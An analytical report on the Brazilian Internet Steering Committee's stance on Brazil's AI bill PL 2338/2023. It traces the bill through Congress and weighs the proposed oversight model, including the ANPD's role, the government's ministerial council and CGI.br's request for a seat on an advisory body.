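# The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) on the governance model of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

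## What are CGI.br and PL 2338/2023, and where does the bill stand?

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil, or CGI.br) has members from government, business, civil society and academia, and draws up guidelines for the internet in Brazil. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") is the country's main bill to regulate artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it three months later to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. CGI.br supports the bill but wants changes, which it set out in four notes between November 2025 and March 2026. Many of its requests concern which public body should run the new oversight system and whether CGI.br should have a seat in it.

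### The committee and its powers

CGI.br has existed for more than thirty years, but its present form comes from Decree 4.829 of September 2003. The decree provides for 21 members. Nine represent government, eight of them from federal ministries and agencies, including the science ministry as coordinator, and one on behalf of the states' science secretaries. Business and civil society organisations have four seats each, the scientific and technical community has three, and a recognised internet expert has one. The government appoints its own representatives, while business, civil society and the scientific community each elect theirs for three-year terms. Government is the largest bloc but is two votes short of a majority. In internet governance, this kind of mixed membership is called "multistakeholder".

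In a technical note of January 2026, CGI.br (2026) picked out five of the powers it holds under the decree:

- to set strategic guidelines for the use and development of the internet in Brazil;
- to set guidelines for running the registry of .br domain names and for allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network;
- to promote studies and technical standards for the security of networks and services;
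- to recommend procedures, norms and operational standards for the internet;
- to promote research and development programmes, including indicators and statistics.

Nothing on this list gives CGI.br the power to regulate AI. It can recommend a standard to an AI company, but it cannot inspect the company's systems, fine the company or order it to comply. CGI.br's guidelines take direct effect only in the .br registry and the allocation of addresses, because its own operating arm carries them out in those areas.

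That arm is NIC.br (Núcleo de Informação e Coordenação do Ponto BR), a private non-profit whose general assembly consists of CGI.br's members. NIC.br runs the .br registry, distributes IP addresses, operates the exchange points where networks swap traffic, and handles security incidents. Its research centre, Cetic.br, produces statistics on how Brazilians use digital technology, including AI. NIC.br also manages the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory, which collects indicators on AI projects and their effects. The observatory belongs to the part of the federal government's AI plan that supports regulation and governance. NIC.br has a cooperation agreement with the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, for joint teaching and studies on data protection and information security. PL 2338/2023 would put the ANPD in charge of AI oversight.

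CGI.br has shaped law by contributing early to the debate. Its principles for the internet served as a basis for the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on rights and duties online. Its privacy seminar, which dates from 2010, hosted the first discussions of what became the 2018 general data protection law. This is CGI.br's own account, in a document that argues for giving it a new role, so it calls for some caution. But two of its claims rest on statute, which gives CGI.br a right to be heard but no power to decide. The Marco Civil provides for consulting the committee, and the committee has a place on the national council that advises on data protection.

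### From a jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In 2022, when Congress had several AI bills before it, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco issued Act No. 4, which set up a commission of jurists to help prepare a replacement text, according to a Senado Federal committee transcript. Pacheco then introduced PL 2338/2023 under his own name. The bill grew out of the jurists' draft, according to LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA e preocupação com a proteção*. Its opening article proposed general national rules for developing, deploying and responsibly using AI systems, to protect fundamental rights and ensure that systems are safe and reliable (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*).

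The Senate rewrote Pacheco's original bill before sending it to the Chamber. A temporary Senate committee on AI took up the bill with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and may offer a rewritten version, called a substitute. The Senate's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists the steps in his work. He read out a revised report on 4 July 2024, and five days later the committee postponed considering it. In September the committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice, where the speakers included a vice-president of a Washington technology trade council and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Gomes presented further revisions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, by which time senators had filed 198 amendments. On 5 December the committee approved his substitute and asked for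 urgent treatment on the floor.

The full Senate took up the bill on 10 December 2024. Senators had filed another 45 amendments. The sponsor of 14 withdrew them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate adopted the committee's substitute with one wording change in Article 44. Four senators (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) recorded their opposition. In the same decision, the Senate shelved seven other AI bills, the oldest from 2019. It sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

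### Risk categories

The Senate text sorts AI systems by the danger they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, with greater duties for higher-risk systems. The news outlet Brasil de Fato summarised the categories when the Senate voted.

The bill bans AI systems in its highest risk category, excessive risk. These include autonomous weapons, systems that use subliminal techniques to influence behaviour, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of people or groups to induce harmful conduct. The bill also bans real-time facial recognition in public spaces, except in specific situations.

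High-risk systems are legal but subject to extra duties, above all an algorithmic impact assessment, which studies how a system may affect people. This category includes self-driving vehicles, possible uses in water and electricity supply, and selection procedures such as civil-service and university entrance exams. It also covers uses in health, education, criminal investigation and security. The general rules on data protection and fundamental rights apply to all systems below that level. The bill does not list low-risk uses, but Brasil de Fato suggests virtual assistants, translation tools and customer-service systems as likely examples.

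The same technology can fall into different risk categories. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone may count as low risk, whereas Brasil de Fato describes its use for mass surveillance in public spaces as high risk. That description seems to conflict with the ban on real-time recognition in public, but the natural reading would be that uses exempt from the ban are subject to the high-risk duties.

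The bill also provides for continual review of the risk levels, so the categories can change. Much of the law's substance will therefore depend on who reviews them, whereas the overseer of a closed list would mostly just enforce it. This makes the design of the oversight system more important than it might seem from the list of bans.

### The oversight system in the Senate text

The bill creates a National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA, in Portuguese). The system is meant to make regulators cooperate and keep their rules consistent, since AI is used in industries that already have their own regulators. As CGI.br describes it, the system has four main parts.

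| Part of the SIA | Who sits in it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| ANPD | The existing data protection agency | Coordinate the system, issue general rules, and act as "residual regulator" for activities that have no regulator of their own |
| Sectoral authorities | Existing regulators of single industries, such as banking, health or telecommunications | Oversee AI within their own industries |
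| CRIA | Representatives of civil society, productive sectors and people affected by AI | Advise |
| CECIA | Scientists and other specialists in AI | Advise |

The banking regulator would thus oversee a bank's credit-scoring model, under the ANPD's general rules. The ANPD would directly oversee a system used in a sector that no agency supervises. Brasil de Fato also includes self-regulation bodies, through which companies police their own conduct, in the system, but CGI.br does not mention them in its outline.

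CGI.br wants to join CRIA, an abbreviation that stands for different names in two bills. In the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023, it is the Conselho Permanente de Cooperação Regulatória de Inteligência Artificial, or Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation. In the government's companion bill, it is the Comitê de Regulação e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial, or Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation. The Senate version's name suggests a body where regulators coordinate with one another rather than a panel of outside interests. CGI.br nonetheless gives the same membership for both versions, shown in the table, and takes its list of duties from Article 4 of the government's bill, so its description is a more reliable guide to the government's CRIA than to the Senate's.

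That article would give CRIA and CECIA only advisory duties, and neither could make binding rules or punish breaches of them. They would supply material for AI policy, suggest actions to the other members of the system and advise them on technical and scientific questions. They would also hold meetings and debates, and spread knowledge about AI among the public.

### Why the government sent a second bill

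Putting the ANPD in charge creates a constitutional difficulty because the ANPD is part of the executive branch and a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. Under Article 61 of Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce certain kinds of bill, including those that create executive bodies. The Supreme Federal Court has extended this rule to laws that give such bodies new duties.

Lawyers call this defect a *vício de iniciativa*, a flaw in who proposed the law. The court holds that the president's signature does not cure it. If Congress passed PL 2338/2023 alone, a company facing an order from the ANPD could argue that the agency's powers over AI were void from the start. The bans and duties might remain in force without the provisions for enforcing them.

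The federal government responded with PL 6237/2025, which sets up the oversight system on the executive's own initiative. CGI.br says the bill was meant to avoid this flaw and describes it as a complement to the Senate's text. But the bill differs from that text by placing the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), which includes ministries, above the ANPD, and this reopened the question of who should be in charge of oversight.

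### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, which began work in May 2025 with Deputy Luísa Canziani as chair and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by seminars in each of the country's five regions and an international seminar. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November, and the committee was to debate and vote before the end of the year. The plan set the hearing on the SIA for 15 July and listed civil society, government, academia, the ANPD and the regulatory agencies as invitees, but not companies and start-ups, which had places at most of the other hearings.

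The hearings largely kept to schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 between 20 May and 30 September. The later stages fell behind, and the committee was still holding a regional seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before the report was due. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises the seminar for the committee's members.

More than six months later there was still no report. On 9 June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta said Ribeiro had not finished, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies needed to talk to the Senate first. If the Chamber amends a Senate bill, the text goes back to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes. Without prior agreement, the deputies could spend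 months rewriting the bill and still end up with the Senate's version.

In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, the Senate's news service reported that the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, now with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).

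The elections have passed, and the bill appears not to have moved. On 5 November Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still discussed its stage in the Chamber. On 27 November Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur of the AI regulation. At the start of December the Chamber passed a different major technology bill. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, explained that it deals with competition in digital markets and aims to stop large platforms from favouring their own products. News coverage up to early December does not report a Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023.

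## What has CGI.br said and done about the bill, and when?

CGI.br's first known note on PL 2338/2023 dates from 14 November 2025, eleven months after the Senate passed the bill. Before that, the committee had discussed the text, made AI one of its priorities and re-created a working group, apparently without taking a public position.

| Date | What CGI.br issued | Bearing on the bill |
|---|---|---|
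| 26 July 2024 | Resolution 2024/049 | Makes AI a priority for 2024 to 2027, without mentioning the bill |
| 22 November 2024 | Resolution 2024/052 | Re-creates the AI working group |
| 14 November 2025 | Public note | Supports regulation and calls the bill a starting point |
| 23 January 2026 | Public note | Asks the Chamber for time between the rapporteur's substitute and the floor vote |
| January 2026 | Technical note | Deals with the oversight system |
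| March 2026 | Technical note | Proposes changes to the Senate text |

A text becomes CGI.br's position when the full committee, or plenary, approves it. CGI.br's *Ata Reuniao 14 11 2025* (2025), the minutes of the November 2025 meeting, shows that this also applies to texts other than public notes. Renata Mielli, the committee's coordinator, explained that a reply to a government consultation on age checks was a technical text, not a public note, but would still go out only if the plenary agreed. Members also speak about AI for themselves or on behalf of other organisations, and these statements do not commit the committee.

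### Demi Getschko's signature in 2023

Demi Getschko is the president of NIC.br and holds the seat on CGI.br reserved for an internet expert. In November 2023 he signed an open letter from technology and business associations that objected to how fast the Senate was handling the bill. He signed as a professor at PUC-SP, a Catholic university in São Paulo, although the heading of Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial's *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists him alongside the associations, which could suggest that he represented NIC.br. Neither NIC.br nor CGI.br is among the signatories.

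In the letter, the coalition asked the Senate to extend its AI committee's term if possible, carry out a regulatory impact analysis, and wait for several developments abroad, including the end of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the publication of two international technical standards. The coalition pointed out that the jurists had delivered their draft in December 2022, a month after Brazilians first got access to a generative AI platform, and that the European proposal behind much of the bill was still being negotiated.

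The coalition also wanted a law that set general principles, left most oversight to sectoral regulators, and dropped the bill's fixed risk categories. Its example was ANAC, the civil aviation agency, which issued 4,098 rules between 2006 and 2023. The coalition thought ANAC would know better than a central agency how to oversee AI in aircraft. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the request to wait for Europe no longer applies. The argument for sectoral regulators was unaffected, and it came up again when CGI.br discussed the bill.

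### The briefing of July 2024

That discussion took place at the plenary of 26 July 2024, a little over two weeks after the Senate's AI committee had put off considering the bill. According to the minutes published by CGI.br (2024), Mielli wanted an analysis that would help the committee decide whether to make a public statement. Ramon Costa, a technical adviser on the staff, gave the briefing. His slides, CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023 sobre o desenvolvimento, implementação e uso de Sistemas*, listed four main disputes:

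- whether the law should lay down principles or sort systems by risk;
- the absence of credit scoring from the high-risk list, which civil society groups criticised;
- the exceptions that would allow facial recognition for public security and criminal justice;
- the rights of workers, and copyright holders' claims to payment.

Members spent much of the discussion on who should be responsible for harm. Getschko thought that the law should hold the user of a technology responsible, since making developers liable could discourage research. Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, agreed that the law should regulate uses. Rafael Evangelista, who represents the scientific community, objected that "user" is ambiguous. A company that buys a foreign system and deploys it in Brazil is a user, and he wanted it to be liable, but he did not want companies to shift the blame to end users. This ambiguity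 is a problem for Getschko's proposal, since the "user" could be either a bank or its customer.

Mielli thought the committee should look for ways to improve the text, such as the definition of AI and the division of responsibility over a system's life cycle, rather than give a simple yes or no. She acknowledged that members disagreed about who should regulate AI. Bia Barbosa, from civil society, worried that a rushed position would be too superficial to change anything. She suggested commenting only on selected points and proposed a schedule of discussions up to November, when she expected the Senate to vote.

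The plenary approved four follow-up steps, none of which was a note on the bill:

- the staff would set out the disputed points and those of interest to CGI.br;
- the AI working group would meet and prepare a plenary discussion;
- CGI.br would seek closer contact with NIC.br's AI observatory;
- CGI.br might support an event with Mark Coeckelbergh, who writes on the ethics of AI.

On the same day, the plenary did agree to prepare a note on another bill, PL 1845/2024, which would have changed the rules on the connection records used to trace people who share an IP address. NIC.br's security specialists explained why they thought the proposal would not work, and nobody on the committee defended it. Agreement on the AI bill was harder because much of the dispute was about how to divide costs and responsibilities among the groups that sit on the committee.

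The consensus rule, which members revised at that meeting, makes this kind of dispute hard to settle. A proposal now has consensus when a majority of each sector supports it. When all four members from business or from civil society are present, two of them can block consensus by opposing the proposal. CGI.br's internal rules also allow a simple majority vote, but Mielli described this as a last resort that the committee seldom uses. On the AI bill, the committee spoke late and in fairly general terms, as one would expect of a committee that works this way.

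Resolution 2024/049, which CGI.br (2024) adopted at the same meeting, lists AI as one of seven priority themes, along with themes such as data governance, digital inclusion and cybersecurity. The entry on AI includes regulation, research and domestic production among the matters to discuss, but the resolution gives no view of the bill. The committee can revise the list every year.

### No known note before the Senate vote

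Four months later, on 22 November 2024, CGI.br (2024) formally re-created the AI working group through Resolution 2024/052. The Senate voted on the bill 18 days later. The group had nine members: all four business representatives, two each from government and civil society, and Getschko. It included none of the representatives elected by the scientific community. The resolution refers to the debates in Congress but gives the group no instructions about PL 2338/2023.

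CGI.br is not known to have issued a formal note on the bill before the Senate vote, and its later documents suggest that it did not. Its November 2025 note cites Resolution 2024/049 as background but no earlier position on the bill. When the committee listed its recent AI notes in January 2026, the oldest was from June 2025 and concerned sexual exploitation through generative AI. A list of "recent" notes cannot rule out an older one, but it would be odd for the committee to leave out a previous statement on the same bill.

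Other organisations took positions before the floor vote. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, backed Senator Gomes's final report a week before the vote, despite what the organisation saw as setbacks for workers' rights. CGI.br members had known they might miss the vote. In July, Mielli thought it would probably slip past that year's elections and leave more time to prepare, while Cristiano Flores, from the business sector, warned his colleagues not to count on a delay. The vote did come after the elections, but CGI.br does not seem to have produced a position in the extra months.

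CGI.br and NIC.br also hosted parts of the wider debate. By July 2024, Senator Gomes had spoken at a round table organised by the Oscar Sala Chair, which NIC.br runs jointly with the University of São Paulo. NIC.br's AI observatory had a seminar planned for 4 September, and Mielli suggested that CGI.br use it to contribute to the discussion. She and Getschko both said, though, that the observatory takes no side on regulation. Panels at the Internet Forum in Brazil or the privacy seminar do not establish a CGI.br position either, since inviting a speaker does not mean endorsing what the speaker says.

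### Members at the Chamber's hearings

When the bill reached the Chamber, the special committee held hearings with speakers from several sectors, rather like CGI.br's own model. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, found that companies supplied 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the scientific and technical community 15%. The balance varied a lot between hearings. At the 6 August hearing on the governance structure, 57.1% of the speakers came from government and none came from the scientific and technical community.

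No statement made in CGI.br's or NIC.br's name at these hearings has come to light. Bia Barbosa did speak on 10 September, but for Reporters Without Borders, where she coordinates advocacy in Latin America. Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the official transcript, introduces her only in that role, and she gave her five recommendations as the organisation's. She asked deputies to:

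- keep "information integrity" among the law's foundations;
- make AI providers prevent harmful deepfakes, with clear liability and penalties;
- classify systems that give people access to news as high risk;
- delete Article 77, which leaves AI for moderating and recommending content to a separate law;
- keep the provisions that compensate journalism for the use of its content.

Barbosa's account of how Article 77 came about helps explain what CGI.br asked for later. She said that an earlier Senate text had treated content moderation and recommendation as high risk, but that pressure from the platforms shortly before the vote got this removed and Article 77 added. She was campaigning against the change, so this is one side's version.

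At the same hearing, Diogo Cortiz, who teaches at PUC-SP, criticised the bill's definitions, a concern Mielli had also raised in 2024. The bill uses "AI agents" for the developers, distributors and deployers of a system. Most people in the industry now use the term for software that acts with some autonomy, and Cortiz expected the double meaning to cause confusion. He also criticised the definition of generative AI because its list of outputs omits examples such as 3D models and biological data. He appears in the transcript as an academic, and his comments, like Barbosa's, are not a CGI.br position.

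### The public note of November 2025

CGI.br took a position on the bill on 14 November 2025, eleven days before the rapporteur's report was due. In its *Nota Pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025), the committee supports regulating AI in Brazil and describes the bill as a "ponto de partida" (starting point) that needs improvements and adjustments. It promises to comment again once the rapporteur has presented his version.

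In the note, CGI.br supports the bill's general approach more than its wording. It takes a clear position on only the first of the four disputes in Costa's briefing. It asks Congress to keep and strengthen the risk categories and the rules on transparency and on explaining how systems work, arguing that AI is a human product and is not neutral. This position conflicts with the letter Getschko had signed two years earlier. The note does not mention credit scoring, facial recognition or copyright. It contains nothing specific about workers' rights and does not address how developers and users should share liability.

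Much of the rest of the note concerns economic development. CGI.br welcomed the chapter on innovation, which encourages public purchases of Brazilian AI and provides for test environments where companies can try out new systems. It asked for lighter duties for small companies, research institutions and new Brazilian firms, and for attention to the environmental effects of data centres. The note also backs the bill's decentralised oversight system, coordinated by the ANPD. It was presumably approved because it appealed to members from both business and civil society, but that broad appeal came at the expense of detail about how CGI.br would change particular articles.

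### The request for time in January 2026

The rapporteur missed his deadline, and the bill was back on CGI.br's agenda on 23 January 2026. CGI.br's minutes of the meeting, *Ata Reuniao 23 01 2026* (2026), record that Mielli opened the item by remarking that the rapporteur's report had still not appeared. The plenary then approved a second public note, which is mostly about procedure. In *Nota Pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação* (2026), CGI.br asks the Chamber to guarantee "tempo adequado" (adequate time) between the presentation of the substitute in the special committee and the final floor vote, so that the different sectors can read the proposal and respond to it properly.

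A fast vote in the Chamber could make it hard for CGI.br to comment on the substitute, as it had promised to do. The plenary must approve any comment, and it usually meets about once a month. Its meetings of October, November and December 2025 were four weeks apart, and the next came six weeks later. In the Senate, only five days passed between the AI committee's approval of the final substitute and the floor vote. At that speed, the Chamber could publish a new text and pass it between two CGI.br meetings. CGI.br can hold emergency meetings online, but members would still have to consult their sectors and find a majority in each.

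The Senate phase had also shown how hard it can be to follow a bill while it is being revised. At the July 2024 meeting, Barbosa reported that Gomes had presented a new version and said which amendments he had accepted, but had not formally filed the text, so outsiders could not read it. Costa recalled that new drafts of an earlier bill on digital platforms had kept introducing new problems. Participants in a hearing held before the substitute exists cannot catch such problems, however many sectors they represent.

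People who want strong regulation also argued for speed. Carneiro and Fernandes report that at the Fortaleza seminar in November 2025, André Lucas Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, called for an urgent vote to avoid lobbying in an election year. He rejected the complaint that the bill was too rigid, saying it was more flexible than the European model. On this view, delay favors companies with permanent staff in Brasília, which can make more use of the extra time than a volunteer group can. Barbosa herself had given the chair and the rapporteur campaign caps calling for AI regulation "now".

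CGI.br tried to accommodate both concerns, and in the same note it stressed the urgency of a balanced law. The two requests are compatible if the interval is short. A few weeks to read a finished text is a much smaller demand than the coalition's in 2023, which would have tied the Senate's timetable to negotiations abroad. But CGI.br did not say how many days would be enough, so the Chamber could allow a week and claim to have complied. It also did not say how the time should be divided between the special committee and the floor, so the committee could approve the substitute almost at once if the floor vote came later.

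The Chamber has not yet had to decide on the request. The vote was delayed until after the October 2026 elections anyway, and none of the reasons Motta gave in June had to do with CGI.br. Fernandes had feared such a delay, and it did not bring the benefit CGI.br wanted because there was no new text to study.

CGI.br's technical note of March 2026 proposes changes to specific powers and duties in the bill. The note came out before any substitute, so it addresses the text the Senate passed, and some of its requests may need rewriting if Ribeiro changes the articles concerned. CGI.br has not yet published the comment it promised in November 2025 on the rapporteur's own version.

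## Who should oversee AI, according to CGI.br, and what role does it seek?

CGI.br wants existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries, with the ANPD coordinating them and overseeing activities that have no regulator. It also wants a seat on CRIA, one of the system's advisory bodies. It has not said whether it supports the government's proposal to place a council of ministers above the ANPD, although the agency's independence depends on that choice.

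### The polycentric model

In its November 2025 note, CGI.br praised the bill's "polycentric" design, which spreads authority among several bodies. It welcomed the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA, the national oversight system. It also asked that sectoral authorities keep the powers they already hold by law and take part in making the rules. For parts of the AI supply chain that have no regulator, CGI.br wants proportionate rules suited to the activity.

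CGI.br gave little argument for this design beyond its attention to the needs of each sector. Palma (2025) argues for it more fully in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*. AI monitors dams, reads clinical tests and manages highway traffic, and she thinks no single agency could have the expertise or the budget to regulate all of it. She adds that regulated companies might capture such a "super agency". But she thinks a network still needs one dedicated authority to write common rules and step in where there is no regulator.

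Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) contrast this approach with the European Union's, which they describe as centralised. The European Commission has an AI Office and Spain created a national agency for AI, whereas Brazil would rely on agencies it already has. These two endorsements are not fully independent, since Bioni is a director of Data Privacy Brasil, which commissioned Palma's opinion.

### A bank and a tenant-screening firm

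Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and a small firm uses nearly the same model to tell landlords which applicants are likely to pay the rent. The Central Bank regulates the bank, but suppose no agency regulates tenant screening.

Under the Senate text, both companies would follow the ANPD's general rules on what to disclose about a system, how to carry out an impact assessment and how to report serious incidents. The Central Bank could add rules for banks, decide whether lending models are high risk, review the bank's impact assessment and punish violations. For tenant screening, the ANPD would do all of this itself.

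The two companies could end up with different duties for using the same technique. If the Central Bank left lending models off its high-risk list and the ANPD put tenant screening on its own list, the small firm would face stricter duties. That might be justified, since the Central Bank already supervises banks in other ways, but CGI.br presumably wants to avoid this sort of result when it asks for proportionate rules.

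The bank would have to deal with the ANPD as well as the Central Bank. The ANPD would keep its data protection powers, and Article 49 of the Senate text lets it audit high-risk systems without limiting those audits to unregulated activities. The government's bill divides audits more clearly, leaving them to the sectoral authority, or to the ANPD where there is none.

The ANPD would probably oversee the developer that sold the model to both companies, because the Central Bank has no obvious authority over a software firm. CGI.br's wording seems to allow for this. It refers to sectors of AI's "value chain" that lack a regulator, which could include developers as well as the industries that use their products. The executive would have some control over these boundaries, since both bills let it list the sectoral authorities that belong to the system.

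### Why the ANPD?

CGI.br explains its choice of the ANPD only briefly, saying that the role is consistent with the agency's work on the general data protection law and on the ECA Digital, the 2025 law that protects children online.

In ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), a set of proposals from May 2024, the agency's staff had already argued that it was the most suitable body to lead because data protection, like AI, cuts across the public and private sectors. At the time, the draft bill left the choice of coordinator to the executive.

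This reasoning works well for the loan and tenant models, which process personal data, but less well for a system that monitors a dam. As a coordinator, the ANPD could leave dams to the agency that specializes in them. As a residual regulator, it would have no such agency and would need the technical knowledge itself. CGI.br did not discuss whether the ANPD has the staff or money for this in addition to its duties under two other major laws.

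### How much power should the coordinator have?

Agreement on the ANPD leaves open how far it could overrule other regulators. In its 2024 proposals, the ANPD asked for the exclusive right to apply the AI law's penalties, for its powers over AI to prevail over related powers of other public bodies, and for the final say within the administration on what the law means. It would have had to consult sectoral regulators, but in the example above only the ANPD could have fined the bank under the AI law. The Senate did not go that far, and Article 48 of its text lets sectoral authorities impose penalties in their own areas.

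Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) would return some power to the ANPD. Sectoral authorities could issue specific rules only on the basis of parameters the ANPD had already set. The ANPD could also review their high-risk classifications and would have priority in opening investigations. This would deal with the mismatch between the bank and the tenant-screening firm, because the ANPD could correct either list. But it would also cause delay, because the Central Bank could not write AI rules for banks until the ANPD had written its own. Data Privacy Brasil would also add Cade, the competition authority, to the system.

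Palma's opinion, though written for the same organisation, pulls partly the other way. Palma points out that the bill lets the ANPD issue "general rules" without defining them, so the agency could interpret the term very broadly and take over decisions that belong to sectoral regulators. She would limit these rules to four areas:

- cases the law specifies;
- uniform exercise of the rights in the bill;
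- coordination of the system;
- safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies.

CGI.br asks that the SIA respect sectoral powers, a position closer to Palma's than to the ANPD's in 2024. This request also suits one of the committee's members, the telecommunications regulator Anatel, which would be a natural sectoral authority. CGI.br has not said what should happen when the ANPD and a sectoral regulator disagree, the point on which the proposals differ most.

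Opponents of a strong ANPD focused on its residual role. In *Complementação de voto*, his report on the last amendments in the Senate committee, Gomes describes how three senators tried to delete it. Two of them, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, objected that the draft granted the power twice and gave one agency too much authority. Gomes replied that the power filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone else's. The Senate kept it in Article 47. This seems right, because without that article the tenant-screening firm would have no regulator under the AI law, while a bank using the same model would have one.

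The technology and business coalition of 2023 had also wanted sectoral regulators to do most of the oversight. Business criticism continued after the government sent its companion bill. In May 2026, the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that, unless Congress changed it, the law could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it was supposed to provide. Having more overseers makes it harder for a company to know whose rules apply, but a single agency would have to learn every industry from scratch.

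### The ANPD or a council of ministers

The government introduced PL 6237/2025 on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. CGI.br approved a technical note on the bill less than seven weeks later. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the bill's text, which differs from the Senate's in several ways.

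| | PL 2338/2023 | PL 6237/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest body | ANPD | CBIA, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD |
| Binding general rules | ANPD | ANPD, which must also implement the CBIA's strategic guidelines |
| New high-risk uses | Sectoral authorities, or the ANPD where there is none | The same bodies, but the CBIA can require them to open a review |
| CRIA | A forum for cooperation with sectoral authorities and civil society | An advisory committee of civil society and business |

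In the January note, CGI.br promised to contribute to the debate on the most suitable arrangement, taking both bills into account. It accurately described the ANPD's place in each bill and welcomed both as diverse and collaborative, in line with its own principles for internet governance. It then requested a seat, but did not say which design was better.

The November note does not settle the matter, because CGI.br welcomed the ANPD as coordinator before the government's bill existed and so was not choosing between the agency and the CBIA. CGI.br has not withdrawn that support, but the support is consistent with either bill, since the ANPD would write general rules under both.

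The choice matters most for the ANPD's independence. The CBIA would approve strategic guidelines for regulating AI, guide the division of work among sectoral authorities and set the guidelines regulators would follow when relaxing or waiving duties. The president can dismiss ministers at will, and on a full council they would outnumber the ANPD five to one. The bill leaves the voting rules to later regulation.

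The federal government also uses AI. If a ministry used a high-risk system to decide who receives benefits, the ANPD would monitor its transparency while the minister might sit on the council that approved the ANPD's guidelines. In 2024, the ANPD asked that the lead authority have fixed terms for its directors, financial autonomy and no hierarchical superior, partly because that authority would have to regulate the public sector. The CBIA would also be responsible for promoting the AI industry, so ministers could face pressure to be lenient with companies they were trying to help.

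There is a reasonable case for the CBIA. AI policy involves jobs, industrial investment and foreign relations, and voters can hold an elected government responsible for those choices more easily than a data protection agency. The council could not fine a company or add a use to the high-risk list alone, and it would have to consult the rest of the system before approving guidelines. But it would not have to follow the advice it received, and the bill requires the ANPD to implement the guidelines the council approves. A council limited to industrial policy would keep most of these benefits with much less risk to the regulator.

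CGI.br gave no reason for staying out of this dispute, but a possible one can be inferred from its membership. Under its consensus rule, a note against the CBIA would have needed support from most of its government representatives, who would have been criticising their own government's bill.

### The case for a seat on CRIA

CGI.br was much more definite about its own role. It argued that it should join CRIA because it already does what CRIA would do, and it went through the five functions that PL 6237/2025 gives the advisory bodies.

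| Function | What CGI.br offers |
|---|---|
| Supply material for AI policy | Statistics on AI use from Cetic.br, and the Brazilian AI observatory |
| Suggest actions to other members of the system | Its power to issue internet guidelines, and its contributions to laws on the internet, data protection and children online |
| Give technical and scientific advice | The same record, and research by NIC.br's centres |
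| Hold meetings and debates | The yearly Internet Forum in Brazil, which draws thousands of people, and seminars on AI, privacy and other subjects |
| Spread knowledge about AI | A school of internet governance, a youth programme and technical courses that now include AI |

CGI.br's experience fits the role it seeks well in statistics, events and teaching, where it can point to work on AI itself. The fit is weaker for technical advice, because contributing to a data protection law does not show that a committee can judge whether a medical model is safe or a hiring model is fair. NIC.br's researchers might be able to make these judgments, but CGI.br did not describe any work of that kind.

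The similarity of duties also doesn't show that CGI.br should have a seat on CRIA. CGI.br already publishes statistics and organises debates without one, and the ANPD could use them either way. A seat would add a regular opportunity to comment before the ANPD or the CBIA decides something. That is a better argument for membership, but CGI.br did not make it.

#### Does running the internet's resources qualify it?

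CGI.br also pointed out that AI depends on the internet for training models, collecting current data and reaching users, and that CGI.br and NIC.br manage resources the Brazilian internet needs. This shows that they have a stake in AI policy, but not that they have much expertise in AI. AI also depends on electricity, which does not qualify a power company to assess a hiring model. The experience of CGI.br and NIC.br would be useful where AI affects networks, for example in cyberattacks or the automated collection of web pages, but would add little in a dispute about diagnosing patients.

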